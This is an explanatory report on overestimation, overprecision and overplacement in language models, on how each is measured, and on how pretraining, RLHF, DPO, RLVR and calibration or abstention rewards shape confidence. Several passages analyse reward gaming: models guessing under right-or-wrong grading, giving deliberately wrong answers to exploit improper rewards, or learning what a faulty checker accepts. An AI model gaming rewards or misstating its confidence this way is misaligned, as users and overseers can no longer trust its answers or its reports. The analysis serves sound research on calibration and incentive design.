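# How training objectives shape three kinds of overconfidence in language models

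## The three kinds of overconfidence and how each is measured in a language model

A language model is a program that generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words or word-pieces, picking one, and repeating. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, and their answers are sometimes wrong, so users need some indication of how far to trust each one. A model is overconfident when the confidence it expresses, or the confidence its probabilities imply, is higher than its performance warrants. Confidence here is a number that researchers read off the model's output, whether or not the model feels sure of anything.

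Overconfidence in a language model can mean three different errors. The model can be too certain of what it says, overestimate its score on a test, or rate itself too highly against other models or people. Developers train a model in stages, each with its own objective, and an objective that worsens one error might not affect another, or might even reduce it. Finding out requires measuring each error separately, which psychologists had learned to do for people well before language models were in wide use.

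### Definitions and formulas

The standard definitions come from Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). They searched a database of the psychological literature and found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things.

Overestimation is believing that one's performance is better than it is. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated her score. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation. Overprecision is being more certain of a belief than its accuracy warrants. About 31% of the studies examined it, typically by asking people for 90% confidence intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile and counting how often the intervals contained the true value. Overplacement is believing that one's performance is better relative to others than it is. Only about 5% of the studies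 examined it, although there is more research on it under the name "better-than-average effect".

As formulas:

- overestimation = expected own score − actual own score
- overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of others) − (actual own score − actual score of others)
- overprecision = stated certainty − hit rate

The second bracket in the formula for overplacement is easy to forget, but without it, a model that correctly predicts how far it will outperform its rivals would be counted as overplacing itself.

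Suppose a model takes two 100-question tests. Before each test, a researcher asks it to predict its own score and the average score of a comparison group. These predictions are its "expectations".

| | Expected own | Actual own | Expected others | Actual others | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 80 | 65 | 70 | 60 | +15 | (80 − 70) − (65 − 60) = +5 |
| Test 2 | 40 | 25 | 45 | 22 | +15 | (40 − 45) − (25 − 22) = −8 |

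Overestimation is +15 on both tests. On the second, the model's estimates put it five points below the others, but it scores three points above them, so it *underplaces* itself by eight points. The sign of the last column therefore can't be inferred from overestimation alone.

To measure certainty, which neither column covers, the researcher also asks the model for a 90% interval around its expected score. If the model gives 72 to 88 on the first test, its score of 65 falls outside the interval. A single miss proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one time in ten. But if the model gives such intervals on 20 tests and only 12 contain the score, its hit rate is 60% instead of the stated 90%, so it is overprecise by 30 percentage points. The direction of the misses doesn't affect this measure. A model that always predicts 45 to 55 and always scores 65 underestimates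 itself every time, but it is also badly overprecise.

### Why the three can move in opposite directions

Moore and Healy's explanation starts with someone who has finished a quiz but does not yet know her score. She had expected to score, say, 50 out of 100, and taking the quiz gave her a rough impression of how she did. Because that impression is noisy, her best estimate lies between it and her prior expectation. If the quiz was much harder than she expected, her estimate is above her true score. She knows even less about how the other quiz takers did, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to 50. She therefore overestimates her own score, overestimates theirs by more, and concludes that they beat her. If the quiz was much easier than she expected, she underestimates her own score, underestimates theirs by more, and concludes that she beat them.

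The model behind this is short. A person's score is *S + L*, where *S* is the average score on the quiz (its easiness) and *L* is her own luck or skill. Her impression is her score plus an error *E*. Write *m* for the prior expectation, *y* for the impression, and *v* for the variance of each component. If everything is normally distributed, Bayes's rule gives two estimates of the same form, *w·m* + (1 − *w*)·*y*, with different weights on the prior:

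- for her own score, *w* = *v*(E) / [*v*(S) + *v*(L) + *v*(E)]
- for someone else's score, *w* = [*v*(L) + *v*(E)] / [*v*(S) + *v*(L) + *v*(E)]

(Moore and Healy print the larger weight in their formula for the quiz taker's own score. This looks like a slip, since they also say that an error-free impression should be taken at face value, and only the smaller weight has that property.)

If the variances of *S*, *L* and *E* are 200, 100 and 100, the weight on the prior is 0.25 for her own score and 0.5 for other people's. On a hard quiz where everyone scores about 20, she expects 27.5 for herself and 35 for the others, so she overestimates her score by 7.5 and underplaces herself by 7.5. On an easy quiz where everyone scores about 80, she expects 72.5 for herself and 65 for the others, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself by the same amount. These errors come from missing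 information, not from faulty reasoning.

To test this, Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Participants assigned a probability to each possible score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned the most by reporting honestly. On easy quizzes, with a mean score of 8.86, they underestimated themselves by 0.22 points and overplaced themselves by 0.48. On hard quizzes, with a mean of 0.71, they overestimated themselves by 0.79 and underplaced themselves by 1.36. Quizzes of medium difficulty produced almost no error of either kind. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64. Within any one quiz it was positive, averaging 0.29, because both formulas include the participant's guess about her own score. A study that uses a single test can therefore find that the two errors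 rise together and miss that difficulty moves them in opposite directions.

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. The intervals closest to 90% confidence averaged 90.5% confidence but contained the true score 73.1% of the time. The theory does little to explain why. It does predict that people with narrower intervals will make smaller estimation errors because they have better information, and the data supported this. Moore and Healy's abstract describes this as overprecision reducing the other two errors, but they correlated those errors with the width of the intervals, which measures precision whether or not it is excessive. Forcing someone to state wider intervals would not by itself change the expected score in the middle of the interval.

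Psychologists still disagree about how separate the three kinds of overconfidence are. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, report that all three share a common core that is stable within a person over time. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found some stability across domains and occasions but judged the evidence for a trait to be mixed. A common core is consistent with the negative correlation across quizzes, because some people may be more overconfident than others in every sense even if a harder test raises everybody's overestimation and lowers their overplacement. For language models, the equivalent distinction is between comparing different models and comparing one model's results on different tests.

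The theory may not apply to language models, and this has to be tested. Its key assumption is that people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. A language model learns from text that contains a good deal of information about how people do on exams but, because the text predates the model, little or none about how that particular model does. If the model did have better information about others than about itself, the same arithmetic would reverse the theory's prediction, and hard tests would produce overplacement.

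### The trouble with asking about one answer

Most studies of language models ask the model some version of "how sure are you of this answer?" rather than asking it to estimate its score. They then compare its stated confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Psychologists have long used this design, which appears in about 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted. One such experiment asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then asked them for the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their answer was correct.

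Asking people how confident they are in an answer cannot separate overprecision from overestimation. Someone who is 95% sure of her answers about absinthe but right 70% of the time is too certain of her beliefs, which is overprecision, and overrates her chance of being right, which is overestimation. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Moore, acknowledge this limitation of their own work in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%, and wrote that measures of this type "perfectly confound" the two errors. Other researchers use only one of the labels. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five models for confidence in their answers to reasoning problems and reported that the models "overestimate"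 their probability of being correct by between 20% and 60%, though "overprecision" would have been just as accurate.

As a remedy, Michael and colleagues suggest asking for an estimated score on a whole test and then for the certainty attached to that estimate. This can show that someone underestimated her score but was too certain of the estimate, like a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) distinguishes all three kinds with the example of a person who is sure that she scored below 60% and came last, when she got 75% and finished around the class average. She has underestimated and underplaced herself, but she is overprecise.

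This remedy is hard to apply to a person who takes a test once, because one actual score isn't enough to determine how wide her probability distribution should have been. Prims and Moore therefore measured overprecision on people's estimates of *other* participants, whose scores do form a distribution. In their first study, those estimates had more than twice the variance of the actual scores, which is underprecision. But the same participants were on average 46% sure of the score they thought they had most likely achieved and were right 18% of the time, which is overprecision. The problem is smaller with a language model, because a researcher can give it hundreds of tests and count hits across them.

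Few studies of models have gone this far. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) come close on the score estimate in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They showed three models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. They collected the models' answers to the questions in a separate prompt. This measures overestimation, but not how certain a model is of its estimate. They also computed a placement score, using the same model playing an expert, a layman or a random person as the "others". Their formula subtracts in the opposite order from Moore and Healy's, so a positive score means that the model's estimate for others was more inflated than its estimate for itself.

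### Naming confidence by how it was read

Since single-answer confidence belongs to neither kind alone, it needs a neutral name, and the most informative one says how the researcher obtained the number. There are three common ways:

- **Token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to a word or word-piece, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer.
- **Sampled-answer confidence** comes from putting the same question to the model many times. If 14 of 20 samples give the same answer, after grouping answers that mean the same thing, it is 70%.
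- **Stated confidence** is the probability of being right that the model writes out, as in "I am 85% sure."

The rest of this report uses one of these names for single-answer confidence, rather than calling it overestimation or overprecision. It uses "overestimation" only when a model predicts its chance of completing a task or its score on a set of tasks. It uses "overprecision" only when certainty can vary separately from the estimate it belongs to, as with intervals.

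How confidence is measured can change the result a great deal. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports how often a model expressed certainty in situations where it should have been uncertain. The rate was 14% when the model expressed its confidence in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale. Xu and colleagues also got quite different results from different measures on expert-level physics questions, of which Llama-3-70B got a little over a third right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 47 points for ordinary stated confidence, about 26 for token probability, and about 17 when the model only estimated how many of ten questions it could answer.

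Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning has named option C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, so its probability mostly reflects the sentence before it. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem and present their planned analysis of token probabilities only with that caveat. In the models where they could compare the two measures, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. Models also round their stated confidence. In one of the tasks, 91% of the figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five.

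A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models express more confidence in their own answer than in the identical answer from a user, whether or not the answer is correct. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, since the answer is the same in both cases.

### Measures of calibration and discrimination

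Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 35 right. On the other 50 it states 60% and gets 30 right.

The simplest summary is average confidence minus accuracy, which here is 75% − 65%, or 10 points of overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here that is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10, which matches the simple gap. But if the model had stated 50% confidence in the second group and been right 70% of the time, overconfidence in one bin would cancel underconfidence in the other. The simple gap would then be zero and the ECE 0.20. ECE alone can show that a model's confidence is off, but not that it is too high, so Michael and colleagues report both.

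Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example's AUROC is 0.55, which is poor. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a model that put 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one would score 1 despite being very overconfident about its mistakes.

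The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives 0.25.

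Keeping the same 100 answers and changing only the confidence attached to them shows how the measures differ:

| Confidence stated on the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| 65% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |

The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. A training method that lowers ECE may have moved a model from the first row to either the second or the third, and ECE would be the same in both cases.

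For numerical estimates, the usual measure is interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true answer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for 99% intervals on rough estimation questions and found that 65% of the intervals contained the true answer. Because a model can raise its coverage simply by giving very wide intervals, the researchers also use the Winkler score, which adds the width of an interval to a penalty for any miss. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true answer and the nearest end of the interval. The interval of 72 to 88 from the first test above, with an actual score of 65, would have a Winkler score of 16 + 20 × 7 = 156, where lower is better.

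### The usual order of training

Almost every training study compares these measures before and after a stage of a model's development, and the stages usually come in this order.

In *pretraining*, developers train the model to predict the next word-piece across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of example requests with good responses. The model learns the format of a chat assistant at this stage.

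*Preference tuning* trains a model on judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the original model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the original model directly on the judged pairs.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts problems such as math or programming tasks, and an automatic check of its answer determines the reward. Developers can set the reward so that a wrong answer scores worse than declining to answer.

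Not every model goes through all of these training stages, and developers sometimes repeat or interleave them. Developers may save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage. If they release several checkpoints, outsiders can run the same confidence test on each. Temperature scaling often appears in the same studies, but it is a correction applied after training. It divides the model's output scores by one fitted constant, which makes its token probabilities less or more extreme.

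## What theory predicts from each training objective

A training objective is a formula that scores each of a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to improve its average score. If the formula includes a measure of confidence, we can use simple algebra to find the level of confidence that gives the best average score. If it doesn't, training may still change the model's confidence, but nothing in the formula would make it match the model's accuracy.

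### Log loss in pretraining

Pretraining minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word-piece that actually came next. Suppose that sentences of a certain kind continue with "Paris" 70% of the time and with "Lyon" the other 30%. A model that always gives "Paris" the probability *q* has an average loss of

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.611. At *q* = 0.9 it is 0.765, because the loss falls a little on the "Paris" sentences but rises a lot on the others. Whatever the true frequency, the average loss is lowest when *q* equals it, which makes log loss a proper scoring rule. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that average log loss equals a constant plus the divergence between the frequencies in the data and the model's probabilities, so a model that minimises it learns to match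 those frequencies. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so the same reasoning applies.

On a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, this is enough to predict that the token probability will be calibrated. On an open question, a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and log loss applies to the tokens in each string, not to the meaning the strings share. So it isn't obvious that sampled-answer confidence, which groups the strings by meaning, should also be calibrated.

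### Why confidence in a meaning can be calibrated too

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's sampled-answer confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment from a certain simple family would lower the model's log loss on those questions. For example, wherever the top answer has 70% of the probability, an adjustment might scale down the probability of every sentence that gives this answer, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

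Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every sentence that gives the top answer by 0.643 and rescaling brings its confidence down to 60%, and the average loss falls by 0.023 per question. More generally, if *c* is the model's confidence, *a* its accuracy and e^τ the multiplier, the average loss changes by

ln(*c*·e^τ + 1 − *c*) − *a*·τ

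This curve bends upwards everywhere and has a slope of *c* − *a* at τ = 0. Therefore, no adjustment helps when confidence equals accuracy, but a small downward adjustment always helps when confidence is higher. The wording of the answer doesn't affect this result because the adjustment scales the probability of every wording by the same factor.

This equivalence holds for any model, however it was trained. To predict that *pretrained* models are calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues need two more claims, and they have only partial proofs of both. The first is that a pretrained model has already learned any adjustment that would lower the loss and is easy to learn. The second concerns which adjustments are easy to learn for a model that writes one word-piece at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, such a model has to start changing its probabilities at the first word.

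They show that such a change is simple if the model can predict its own answer. At each step, the adjusted model would multiply the probability of a candidate word-piece by 1 − *g* + *g*·e^τ, where *g* is the chance that the response ends in the top answer if that word-piece comes next. The right τ depends on the model's overall confidence in that answer, so the model needs some estimate of this confidence before it produces the first word. The model only has to predict its own answer, which need not be correct.

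The result is a rule that researchers can test without an answer key: a base model should be calibrated on a set of questions if a small add-on, trained on the model's own samples, can predict the spread of its answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in one word or a full sentence. The same goes for models that have had only supervised fine-tuning. Model size plays no explicit part in the condition.
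- RLHF, DPO and RLVR can break calibration, because they replace log loss with something else. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after these methods, but it doesn't rule it out.
- Written reasoning before the answer can break calibration even in a base model, because the model often can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem.

Their own tests on released models broadly support all three.

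A calibrated base model can still state many falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a simpler version of the same argument, with one adjustment at one probability threshold, and conclude that calibration makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose a base model has learned nothing about a person's birthday. If it matches frequencies, it spreads its probability over the 365 dates. Its sampled-answer confidence is then appropriately tiny, but each sample states a specific date without hedging and is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such cases are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a standard proxy for facts that don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

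### Limits of the pretraining argument

The argument is about sampled-answer confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether stated confidence also becomes calibrated. Log loss gives no direct reason to expect that it does. When someone writes "I'm 90% sure" in a training text, the model lowers its loss by predicting what that person would write, and that person's accuracy has little to do with the model's own.

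The questions also have to resemble the training text. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, doesn't meet this condition, and Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on it would be consistent with their theory. The prediction covers only the model's confidence in its top answer, because calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers at once would take a much larger family of adjustments, too large for a model to learn efficiently.

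During pretraining, a model always predicts the next word-piece of a text that somebody else wrote. When it generates a long output, it continues from its own text, so small errors enter the context and can lead to larger ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the randomness (entropy) of a model's text with its log loss on human text, which should be equal if the model is calibrated in this sense. The paper cites an earlier result that the gap between them at step *t* can be as large as ε + √(ε*t*), where ε measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.11 at the first step and 1.01 at the hundredth.

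More training data may not help much. Cao and colleagues analyse a toy model that goes wrong whenever it produces a word-piece it saw only once in training. The chance of this is proportional to *m*^(1/α − 1), where *m* is the amount of training data and α describes how quickly frequency drops from common words to rare ones. For computer code they measured an α of 1.5, which means that cutting the chance tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. For ordinary prose α is close to 1, so extra data makes almost no difference.

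This drift makes the text too random, which is a form of underconfidence, so it doesn't explain overconfidence. The usual remedy is to lower the sampling temperature or cut off unlikely word-pieces. This concentrates the model's output, so it can raise sampled-answer confidence without further training.

### How rewards sharpen a model's answers

Reinforcement learning replaces frequency matching with the pursuit of a high average reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀(*y*) for the probability of response *y* under the starting model, π(*y*) for its probability after training and *r*(*y*) for its reward. Training then maximises

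Σ π(*y*)·*r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*)·ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum occurs where *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) is the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

So training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

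Suppose the model cannot tell the questions in a pool apart, and answer A is right on 70% of them and answer B on 30%. The pretrained model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, so it is calibrated. If a right answer then earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β = 0.1, the odds of A over B rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × exp(0.4/0.1), or about 127, so the model now answers A 99% of the time. A is still right on only 70% of the questions, so sampled-answer confidence, which used to equal accuracy, now exceeds it by 29 points. With a much stronger penalty, β = 1, the model would answer A 78% of the time.

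This sharpening raises the model's reward. A single answer drawn from the starting model is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and one drawn from the trained model is right almost 70% of the time. But a user who took the most common of many samples from the starting model would already have been right 70% of the time. In this example, training makes single answers more accurate without adding any knowledge, and it makes the model's calibration worse.

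The example works only if the model cannot tell the questions apart. If it can learn the answer to each question, the same reward moves it towards the right answer every time, and near-total confidence is justified. The theory therefore predicts overconfidence where training has concentrated the model's answers without teaching it which ones are right. This may include many questions the model has never seen.

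*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) both leave the KL penalty out of their experiments. Without the penalty, the best policy in the example above is to answer A every time. Ma and colleagues claim that, without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their appendix proves only the weaker result that any mixture of correct responses is optimal, so a model that alternates between two valid solutions gets as much reward as one that always writes the same one. The gap between the claim and the proof matters little for sampled-answer confidence, because two correct solutions to a math problem normally end in the same answer. To explain overconfidence, Ma and colleagues add an informal argument that a small change to a question barely alters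 the model's probabilities but can change which answer is right.

Xie and colleagues also predict sharpening, using a verbal argument rather than a mathematical one. The common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, weight each update by how much better than expected a response did. Over many updates, even a slight advantage can build up until the model gives one response nearly all the probability. Both algorithms limit how far each update moves the model from its previous version. This limit slows the concentration but does not determine where it ends, whereas a KL penalty against a fixed starting model does.

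A correctness reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. A correct response earns 1 whether the model adds "I'm 5% sure" or "I'm 95% sure". In the KL formula, both versions get the same multiplier, so the odds between them don't change. Average stated confidence can still change, because training makes some responses more common and the model may state higher confidence in those. The calibration of stated confidence can also change because accuracy does. The same network produces both the answer and the stated confidence, so training on one can affect the other. The reward doesn't correct any of these changes.

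### Preferences constrain only relative probabilities

The formula for the optimum is the same in RLHF, where *r*(*y*) is the score from the reward model, a model of human judgements. That score depends on accuracy only to the extent that the judges' preferences do. If the judges prefer confident wording, RLHF will raise the confidence stated in answers whether or not their accuracy justifies it.

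DPO has no reward model. For a pair of responses, its loss is

−ln σ(β·(ln ρ₁ − ln ρ₂))

where ρ₁ is the preferred response's current probability divided by its starting probability, ρ₂ is the same ratio for the rejected response, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on how ρ₁ compares with ρ₂. Suppose the two responses start at 0.20 and 0.10. A tuned model that gives them 0.40 and 0.10 has exactly the same loss as one that gives them 0.04 and 0.01, because the preferred response has doubled relative to the other in both cases. The latter model has moved most of its probability to responses outside the pair, and this pair's loss is no different for it.

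Log loss is a proper scoring rule, and DPO uses log loss, so it might seem that DPO should produce calibrated models. It does, but the calibrated quantity is the wrong one. As Xie and colleagues explain, DPO fits the probability that a response is *preferred*, not the probability of the response itself. If judges choose response 1 over response 2 in 70% of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when σ(…) = 0.7, which requires

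ρ₁/ρ₂ = (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, this ratio is about 4,800. If the two responses were equally likely before training, the preferred one ends up with 99.98% of their combined probability, even though only a moderate majority of judges preferred it. RLHF with the same β gives the same result if its reward model converts scores into preferences with the same logistic function.

### Rewards for calibrated statements

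A developer who wants calibrated stated confidence can put it into the reward. Damani and colleagues ask the model for an answer and a confidence *q*, and give it

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so the average reward is

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% earns 0.40. For any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability *p* that the answer is right. That reward is *p*², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

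The correctness term is essential to this. With the squared error alone, an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success averages −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns the maximum score of 0. Adding the correctness term raises the honest attempt's average to 0.49 and leaves the deliberate mistake at 0.

More generally, let the reward be λ × correctness − *S*, where *S* is any proper scoring rule on which lower is better. Write *S*(*p*, 1) for the score when the model states *p* and is right, and *S*(*p*, 0) for the score when it is wrong. The average reward for an honest model is

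*W*(*p*) = λ*p* − *p*·*S*(*p*, 1) − (1 − *p*)·*S*(*p*, 0)

Since the stated confidence is already optimal, changing it slightly has no first-order effect on the average reward. The slope of *W* is therefore just λ − *S*(*p*, 1) + *S*(*p*, 0). A better answer never earns less, provided that

*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p*

(The last line of the printed proof omits λ from the slope, but the condition itself is correct.)

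For squared error, the left side is 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1, so Damani and colleagues' choice of λ = 1 is just large enough. With λ = 0.5, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.06 for an honest attempt, and would score higher by giving an answer it expects to be wrong.

Log loss fails the condition for every λ, because ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. With λ = 1, a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. A larger λ narrows that range but doesn't eliminate it. A reward of this form is therefore safe from gaming if its scoring rule is proper and bounded and the weight on correctness is large enough. The proof also assumes that the correctness check is accurate. If the checker accepts wrong answers, the model learns to predict what the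 checker will accept.

Even a reward that meets these conditions doesn't undo sharpening. In the pool of questions above, answer A with a stated confidence of 70% gets an average reward of 0.49, and answer B with a stated confidence of 30% gets 0.09. The difference is 0.40, the same as under the plain correctness reward. If stated confidence always matches the chance of being correct, the KL formula with β = 0.1 again gives A 99% of the time. The model's stated confidence in A would then be calibrated at 70%, while the confidence estimated from repeated sampling would be badly overconfident at 99%.

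### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward of this kind has a built-in conflict between accuracy and calibration. They attach a confidence to each response and define the model's confidence on a question as the average over the responses it might give. They assume that this average is higher than the model's accuracy, and that right responses tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones. Moving probability towards right responses then also moves it towards confident ones, which raises an average that is already too high. They conclude that the gradient that increases accuracy always points partly against the one that reduces calibration error.

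The calibration error compares average confidence with average accuracy, but their proof takes its gradient with accuracy held fixed, even though the other gradient increases accuracy. Suppose 60% of a model's responses are right, and it is 95% confident in those and 85% confident in the rest. Its average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points too high. If ten points of probability move from wrong responses to right ones, average confidence rises to 92%, as they argue, but accuracy rises to 70%, so the gap shrinks to 22 points.

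This isn't peculiar to the example. Write *c* for average confidence, *a* for accuracy and *d* for the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. If the calibration error is (*c* − *a*)², following their steps without holding accuracy fixed gives an inner product between the two gradients of

2(*c* − *a*)·*a*(1 − *a*)·(1 − *d*)

Since *d* can't be more than 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model, so the two goals don't conflict. Other measures of calibration error can give a different sign, and the goals do conflict if the target accuracy is fixed in advance. But the two assumptions alone don't establish a conflict in general.

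Damani and colleagues' proof can hold even if the conflict is real. The proof is about the point where the combined reward is highest, and there the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. The gradient argument doesn't apply at that maximum, because it is about the direction of a small step from an overconfident starting point. A model can also move towards the maximum without losing accuracy, by keeping its answer the same and changing only the confidence figure it writes afterwards. A conflict could still make training slower or less stable, and a run of limited length might then end with lower accuracy than it would have had without the calibration term.

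To avoid the problem, Ma and colleagues apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and a calibration reward only to the stated confidence. The calibration reward is the negative *absolute* difference between the stated confidence and a target. By default, the target is halfway between the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers in a group of eight samples. Averaging over the group makes the target less noisy.

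Absolute distance is not a proper scoring rule, although the paper's theorem about this method assumes one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the target is the single outcome, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30. If the group share is 0.7, the mixed target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right then minimizes its average penalty by stating 85%. Using the group share alone would fix this, but every answer to a question would then have the same target, so training would not reward the model for giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

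### Penalties for wrong answers

Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, declining earns 0, while a guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so guessing is better however small *p* is. A correctness reward in RLVR gives the model the same incentive to guess.

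Their proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model the rule in advance. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer −*k* and "I don't know" 0. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, which is above zero when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *k*/(1 + *k*) = *t*, which gives

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) Some developers instead score wrong answers 0 and give partial credit for declining to answer. A credit of 0.5 leads to the same decisions as *t* = 0.5, because the two schemes differ only in scale and zero point.

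A score based on a single threshold reveals little about how confident the model is. Suppose an answer is right 80% of the time and *t* is 0.75. A model with 80% confidence answers and scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. A model with 99% confidence also answers and gets the same average score. Overconfidence changes the score only when it pushes the model's confidence across the threshold. If the answer were right only 60% of the time, a model with 80% confidence would answer and average −0.6, whereas declining would score 0. Damani and colleagues make the same criticism of abstention rewards, and add that a model that learns to decline hard questions may never learn to solve them.

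Using many thresholds solves the measurement problem. Suppose the model states a confidence *q*, and the grader then draws *t* at random between 0 and 1 and counts the answer only if *q* is above *t*. A right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, which keeps the ratio of penalty to reward at *t*/(1 − *t*). Averaged over all thresholds, the score is *q* − *q*²/2 for a right answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. These are half of what Damani and colleagues' calibration reward gives, so that reward is equivalent to an abstention penalty applied at every threshold. An abstention penalty with one fixed threshold captures only a small part of it.

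### Which kinds of overconfidence each objective scores

The objectives that score confidence mostly score it one answer at a time, so they can't separate overestimation from overprecision. None of them scores a model's prediction of its total on a test. Log loss applies to the probabilities a model gives to different numbers, so it is relevant to overprecision when researchers calculate an interval from repeated samples, but not when the model writes the interval itself.

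None of the formulas includes the performance of other models or people, so training can affect overplacement only indirectly. This conclusion comes from the formulas, not from an experiment. The indirect effect could still be large. On the first example test in the previous section, the model expected to score 80 and scored 65, and it expected the others to average 70 when they averaged 60. If correctness training raised the model's actual score to 75 and left both predictions unchanged, its overestimation would fall from 15 points to 5, and its overplacement of 5 points would become an underplacement of 5 points.

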